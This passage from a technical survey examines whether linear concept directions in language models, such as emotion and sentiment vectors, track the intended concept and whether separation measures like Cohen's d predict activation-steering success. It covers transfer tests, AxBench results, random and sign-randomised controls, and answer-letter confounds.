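A direction that depends on one dataset's quirks should fail on texts from other sources. Maheswaran and Desarkar tested this with directions for six emotions, using Zou and colleagues' method. They paired texts that express one emotion with texts that express another, rather than with neutral text.

The emotion directions were computed from short scenarios that a language model had written to evoke each emotion, then tested on people's descriptions of events, on dialogues and on tweets. A direction was correct on a pair of texts if the one with the right emotion had the higher projection, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table compares the average accuracy across emotions of these directions and of directions computed from each dataset itself.

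| Test texts | Llama 3.1 8B, own directions | Llama 3.1 8B, transferred | Gemma 2 9B, own directions | Gemma 2 9B, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event descriptions | 93% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| Dialogues | 88% | 89% | 93% | 93% |
| Tweets | 75% | 79% | 76% | 77% |

The transferred directions did as well as the datasets' own directions, and slightly better on tweets. For fear alone, they reached 95–97% accuracy on event descriptions, 96–100% on dialogues and 77–78% on tweets. This is good evidence against confounds specific to the scenarios, such as their style or their author. The scores are somewhat inflated because each comes from the layer with the highest accuracy.

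Some confounds could transfer along with the emotion. All the texts appeared in similar prompts that asked the model to infer the emotion, and the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token. That state may partly represent the word the model is about to give as its answer. Computing the directions without this question would show whether the result depends on it. The directions from different datasets also resembled each other only from the middle layers onwards, and some pointed in opposite directions in Gemma's early layers.

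The reasoning features transferred less well. When the researchers ranked the Gemma 3 models' features on each of the two reasoning datasets, the two top-100 lists shared only 11 to 32 features, depending on the model and layer. A feature's rank therefore depends heavily on which reasoning texts the researcher uses. The features that made only one list didn't necessarily fail on the other dataset, since a feature can miss the top 100 and still have a fairly high d.

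### Testing the direction on other concepts

A direction for fear should separate fear texts from neutral texts much better than sad or angry texts from neutral texts. If its d is 3 for fear and 2.8 for sadness, it probably tracks something they share, such as unpleasantness. Vetticaden and colleagues ranked 23 emotions for each story, which is a related test because many wrong emotions would rank near the top if their directions tracked unpleasantness.

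The fear direction can have a nonzero d for a related concept such as sadness. If the within-class spread is the same in all directions, this d equals the sadness direction's d for sadness multiplied by the cosine between the two mean differences. If the cosine is 0.5 and the sadness direction's d is 3, the fear direction's d for sadness is 1.5. Researchers should therefore report d for several concepts, including unrelated ones, for which it should be close to zero.

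Lindsey checked specificity by comparing one text with many directions. Lindsey told Claude to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", then measured the cosine between the hidden states and the vectors for that word and for other words. In Claude Opus 4.1, the cosine for "aquariums" stood out clearly from the others.

An informal replication with Gemma 3 27B found a much smaller effect. The cosine similarity for the target word rose consistently when the model was told to think about that word, but it stayed within the normal range for unrelated words. Vectors computed with Lindsey's template also distinguished poorly between text about a concept and unrelated text. Vectors taken from the word's own tokens in several sentences worked better. A method that works in one model may therefore need new checks in another.

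### When a correlate is part of the concept

A direction that responds to a confound may still track the concept. Fear usually involves a threat, so it is hard to write fear texts without one, and a direction's response to threats could be part of how the model represents fear. The study of reasoning features similarly acknowledges that particular words can be part of how reasoning is expressed.

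Texts in which the concept and the correlate come apart can help separate the two readings.

| | Danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | A hiker meets a bear and panics | A man with a phobia panics at the sight of a button |
| Calm | An expert defuses a bomb with steady hands | A woman reads by the window |

Most datasets contain only texts like the frightened hiker and the woman reading, so fear and danger always occur together. If the dataset has all four combinations of fear or calm with danger or safety, a researcher can compute d between afraid and calm characters separately for dangerous and safe situations. If both values are large, the direction tracks fear. If both are close to zero but texts about dangerous situations score higher than texts about safe ones, it tracks danger.

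Another case can distinguish actual danger from perceived danger. A child who runs happily onto thin ice is in danger but doesn't know it, while the man with the phobia feels threatened by something harmless. A direction that scores high for the man and low for the child responds to perceived threat, which is plausibly part of fear. The opposite result would suggest that the direction responds to dangerous scenes.

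The word "wait" may be part of reasoning when it marks a change of approach, as in "Wait, that can't be right", but not in "Wait for the bus". A feature that responds equally to both tracks the word. One that responds only to the first may track the change of approach, but to check this, the researcher would also need examples in which the model changes its approach without using the word.

The distinction matters more for some uses than others. A direction that tracks dangerous scenes may be good enough for sorting more stories like the ones used to find it. If it were used to monitor for fear, it would miss the man with the phobia and wrongly flag the bomb-disposal expert.

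## Does separation predict what happens when the direction is changed?

Even a direction that tracks the right concept may have no useful effect on the model's output. The fear direction in GPT-2 small separated frightening prompts from calm ones, but adding it to the hidden states did not make the text coherently more fearful. PCA and Cohen's d describe only the hidden states, while the effect of steering also depends on how later layers process the changed states.

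### Reading a concept and using it

Suppose fear raises two coordinates of the hidden state by an average of 1 each. The within-class spread is 2 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second. The later layers use only the first coordinate to predict the next word. The second might be a trace of earlier processing, such as a record that the text contains the word "scream". Training rewards a model for its predictions, so it does little to remove information that later layers don't use.

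| Direction | Cohen's d | Change in the first coordinate per unit of steering |
|---|---|---|
| First axis (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1 |
| Second axis (0, 1) | 4.00 | 0 |
| Mean difference (0.71, 0.71) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Fisher direction (0.02, 1.00) | 4.03 | 0.02 |

A researcher can read fear from the second axis with few errors, but steering along that axis has no effect. The Fisher direction has the highest d, but steering along the mean difference has about 45 times as much effect.

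Adding a small multiple αu of the direction u to the hidden state changes an output score by about α(g·u). Here g is the gradient of the score, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each coordinate of the hidden state. Cohen's d is computed from the mean difference and the within-class covariance, neither of which involves g. A high d therefore doesn't guarantee that steering along u will work, although directions with a high d could still steer well in practice.

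In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions between a regularised Fisher direction and the mean difference. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, with true and false answers from TruthfulQA and positive and negative Yelp reviews. Two directions of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, so they scaled each direction to produce the same average change in next-word probabilities on neutral sentences.

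In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the direction with the highest AUROC. In a wider test over ten layers, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best probing directions in 59 of 60 cases. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers matched the texts used for reading and steering.

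How well directions transfer between models also depends on whether they are used for classification or steering. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between two models' hidden states on neutral text and used it to transfer directions. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC. The mean difference kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, though nine pairs were inconclusive by criteria set in advance.

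If probes steer badly because they rely on directions that later layers barely use, excluding those directions should help. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tests this by restricting linear probes to the 128 directions with the largest estimated effect on later computation. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the probes steered substantially better, often about as well as the mean difference.

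### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a benchmark that scores the same directions on both reading and steering. It covers 500 concepts at two layers in each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, the training data include 72 texts that contain it, written by GPT-4o mini, and 72 that don't, taken from the Gemma model's ordinary responses.

The detection test uses about 72 new texts per concept and measures AUROC. To make the test harder, some of the texts without the concept use a related word in a different sense. For the steering test, the researchers added each direction at 14 strengths while the model answered ten ordinary instructions. They picked the best strength on five instructions and scored it on the other five. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed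 the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
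| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe ranks lower in steering than in detection. It detected concepts about as well as the mean difference, with no statistically significant gap, but its steering score was less than half as high. It even steered slightly worse than PCA, which is much weaker at detection. PCA's AUROC of 0.652 corresponds to a d of only about 0.55 by Salgado's formula, compared with 2.2 for the probe. The steering scores of PCA and the probe are too close for their order to mean much, but the probe's large advantage in detection evidently did not help it steer.

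In the two sparse autoencoder rows, choosing the feature that best separated the training texts, as measured by AUROC, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, while the steering score fell slightly.

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, shows that one direction can do well at both tasks. Its training rewards both detecting the concept and making the model more likely to produce texts that contain it. However, a vector that the researchers trained only to make such texts more likely had an AUROC of 0.912 and the lowest steering score of all, 0.026.

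PCA's poor results come partly from the data. Wu and colleagues took PC1 of the concept texts alone, and centring those texts removes whatever they all share, including the concept. Using both sets of texts made no significant difference, probably because the texts answered varied instructions and the table had a row for every token, so the data also varied in many ways unrelated to the concept. LAT had the same problem because it paired hidden states at random. The benchmark therefore tested PCA without the closely matched texts that its supporters recommend. In Im and Li's comparison, which used matched pairs, the mean difference still steered better than PCA, although the vectors also differed in length.

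High detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because word counts alone gave an AUROC of 0.914. No direction steered well compared with prompting the model, which scored 0.894.

### Separation as a forecast

AxBench compares methods on the same concepts. Separation could still help a researcher who always steers with the mean difference predict which behaviours will respond.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour or attitude. They computed the mean difference from 250 pairs per dataset at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, then steered the model on 500 other questions. They measured the effect as the change in the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour, relative to its score for the other answer.

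Steering worked on average, but for about a third of the questions it moved the model away from the intended answer. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Braun and colleagues measured separation along the mean difference with d′, the absolute value of Cohen's d. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a later and longer account, reports statistically significant rank correlations between d′ and three measures of steering success. Significance alone doesn't show that these correlations are strong, because with 36 datasets a correlation of about 0.33 is significant at the 5% level and would explain only 11% of the variance in ranks.

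Steerability was also significantly predicted by how well the individual differences agreed with their average. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average vector. In the least steerable ones, they were more than four times as long, because they pointed in conflicting directions and mostly cancelled when averaged. A single vector is a poor summary of how the two answers differ in those datasets.

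In less steerable datasets, the two sets of hidden states overlapped along the mean difference but separated completely along the Fisher direction, and the d′ values along these two directions did not correlate significantly. The complete separation is weak evidence that a model can represent a behaviour clearly without being steerable, because the researcher fitted the Fisher direction to 1,000 hidden states with 4,096 coordinates each and scored it on the same hidden states. Random labels would probably have given complete separation too.

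Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖m‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂)

This is half the square of Henry's S. They measured steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the target answer against steering strength. Treating each combination of dataset and layer as one observation, they found correlations of 0.69 to 0.82 between SNR and steerability, depending on the model. Across all the models, the correlation was 0.74 after they controlled for either dataset or layer. The rank correlation was lower, at 0.56, when they controlled for dataset, so a few cases with both high separation and high steerability may account for part of the link.

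Some of the correlation may also come from how the studies set the steering strength. Both added multiples of the raw mean difference m, without scaling it to length one. For small steps, the slope is then g·m, which doubles if m doubles in length. The length of m also appears in d′ and SNR, so a dataset with a longer mean difference gets both a higher separation score and a bigger push. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that on the personality datasets, SNR generally predicted steerability better than the squared length alone, except in one model. Spread therefore seems to matter too, but a test with pushes of equal length, or equal side effects, would be more convincing.

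To explain the link, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial hidden states from a known concept direction and many random ones. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the computed mean difference and the true direction. They suggest that SNR predicts steering because it indicates how accurately the mean difference recovers the concept. However, the concept is the only systematic difference between the two sets in their simulation, while in real texts a difference in genre would also raise SNR. The simulation also has no later layers, so it doesn't test whether a model would use the direction.

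The strongest contrary result comes from *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which finds no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviours. The disagreement may arise because this study measured the gap between the activations without dividing it by the spread, and scored how strongly the steered responses expressed a trait rather than how far an answer's score moved. Separation may therefore predict small shifts between two fixed answers better than it predicts the quality of free text.

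*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a predictor that applies the model's final output step directly to the hidden state at an earlier layer and checks whether the result already favours the right words. If it does not, adding the mean difference has little effect, even if the concept is present in the hidden states. This method estimates g better than Cohen's d does, but it is still only approximate, because a direction in an early layer can also affect the output through the layers in between.

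### Emotion vectors and preferences

In Anthropic's study of emotion vectors, the vectors' correlations with preferences predicted the effects of steering. For 35 emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues measured how strongly the projection onto each vector correlated with Claude's preferences among options. They then steered with the same vectors and measured how the preferences changed. Vectors with a more positive correlation tended to raise preferences more, and the correlation between the two measurements was 0.85.

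This figure is a correlation with preferences, not a Cohen's d. Sofroniew and colleagues related each vector to the behaviour they later tried to change, which is a more direct basis for predicting the effect than separation between stories. For predicting whether a fear direction will make a model refuse more requests, its correlation with refusals is probably more informative than its d on fear stories.

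The 35 vectors are also not independent tests. Valence is the largest source of variation among the study's emotion vectors, so the correlation could come largely from a single pattern in which pleasant emotions go with higher preferences and unpleasant ones with lower preferences.

### Random, high-variance and sign-randomised controls

A large enough push in almost any direction changes what a model writes, so a change in output after steering may have little to do with the concept. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a mean-difference direction, meant to make Qwen3 14B less sycophantic, with three kinds of control. They computed the direction from 128 pairs of answers.

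1. Random directions point anywhere in the hidden-state space.
2. Random directions within the eight leading principal components point only where hidden states vary most.
3. Sign-randomised directions come from the same 128 differences, but a coin flip decides whether to reverse each one before averaging.

Researchers usually give control vectors the same length as the vector they are testing, but vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. They tested 320 directions of each kind. The mean difference shifted the model's score towards the less sycophantic answer by 4.23 on average.

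| Control | Effect exceeded by 5% of controls | Controls that beat the mean difference | Adjusted p-value | Controls with a cosine of at least 0.5 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Within eight leading components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25% |

The mean difference outperformed the random directions most easily. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so this comparison shows only that the mean difference works better than an arbitrary direction. Directions within the leading components had much larger effects, partly because they were more similar to the mean difference. The spread of their cosines implies that about 90% of the mean difference's squared length lay within those eight components, so it was unlike the low-variance concept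 directions that Acharya and colleagues describe.

The mean difference did not beat the sign-randomised directions at the 1% level that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But even a perfect direction could fail this test. If all 128 differences were the same vector, randomly flipping their signs and averaging them would give a much shorter vector along the same line. Rescaling it would give either the original direction or its exact opposite. About half of the controls would then be identical to the direction being tested, so it could not beat them, however many pairs were used. In the actual experiment, the four controls that beat the mean difference were close copies of it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93.

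Luo and colleagues keep their original verdict and treat the failed comparison as a limit on what this control can distinguish. They recommend reporting the cosine between each control and the tested direction alongside the p-value. Shuffling labels to test Cohen's d avoids the problem because the researcher uses the shuffled labels both to find the direction and to compute d.

The average effect held up against the first two controls, and reversing the vector moved the score by −3.90, almost as far in the opposite direction. But the mean difference failed against all three kinds of control on the worst-affected questions, and at least seven of the 128 test questions moved in the wrong direction by 1.5 or more. On a separate set of questions, the score still shifted in Qwen, but accuracy did not reliably improve in any model tested.

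The full test is strict, but a direction for switching from English to French passed it in both Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A direction for making text less toxic passed only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These passes assume that each pair was equally likely to be in either order, and they would have failed if the odds had been slightly uneven.

### Changing the answer format

A direction can pass all of these controls and still steer the wrong thing. If a multiple-choice dataset always uses "C" for the same judgment, a vector that makes the model favour "C" will easily beat random directions. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by keeping the vector fixed and changing what the letters stand for.

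They used NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They computed mean differences between these classes in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, always labelling taboo A, normal B and expected C. They then steered the models under all six assignments of letters to classes. The table shows how far steering moved the models towards the target's original letter and towards its original meaning, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length.

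| A, B and C stand for | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The shift towards the letter persisted in every reassignment, while the shift towards the meaning shrank each time and reversed twice. When the researchers replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3, the effect moved to the corresponding symbol, regardless of where the option appeared in the list. A vector that had favoured "C" now favoured "Z" or "3". A part of the vector with 15.4% of its squared length produced 96.3% of the effect on the letters.

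Balancing the letters when computing the direction, as Panickssery and colleagues did, should remove much of this problem. The timing also contributed, because Gao and colleagues recorded the hidden state just before the answer, when the model is about to produce a letter. They mostly used layers about three quarters of the way through the model, and in their tests at different depths, the effect on letters appeared mainly in later layers.

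The result also varied between tasks. Steering followed the letters overall on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but followed the meaning on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of judgments about everyday actions. The researchers steered in middle layers for Social Chemistry 101 and in later layers for the other two datasets, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference.

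### Classification, steering and removal

An informal comparison from 2023 was an early example of testing directions in several ways. It used Llama 2 7B Chat and the Utility dataset, in which each pair of sentences describes a more pleasant and a less pleasant situation. The researchers computed directions with several methods and used each direction to classify new pairs, steer the model's continuations of sentences, and remove the concept from the hidden states.

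Logistic regression classified best, at about 83% accuracy. The difference between the hidden states for "Love" and "Hate" reached about 78% without any training data, and random directions reached about 60% once the researchers used labels to choose their signs. Most directions could also make the continuations more positive or negative, but in later layers logistic regression did significantly worse at this than the others.

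The researchers deleted each direction from the hidden states and trained a new classifier on what remained. If the direction held most of the information about pleasantness, the new classifier should do little better than chance. Removing the mean difference or PC1 of the paired differences greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy. Removing the logistic regression direction barely changed it, because the new classifier could use the same information along other directions.
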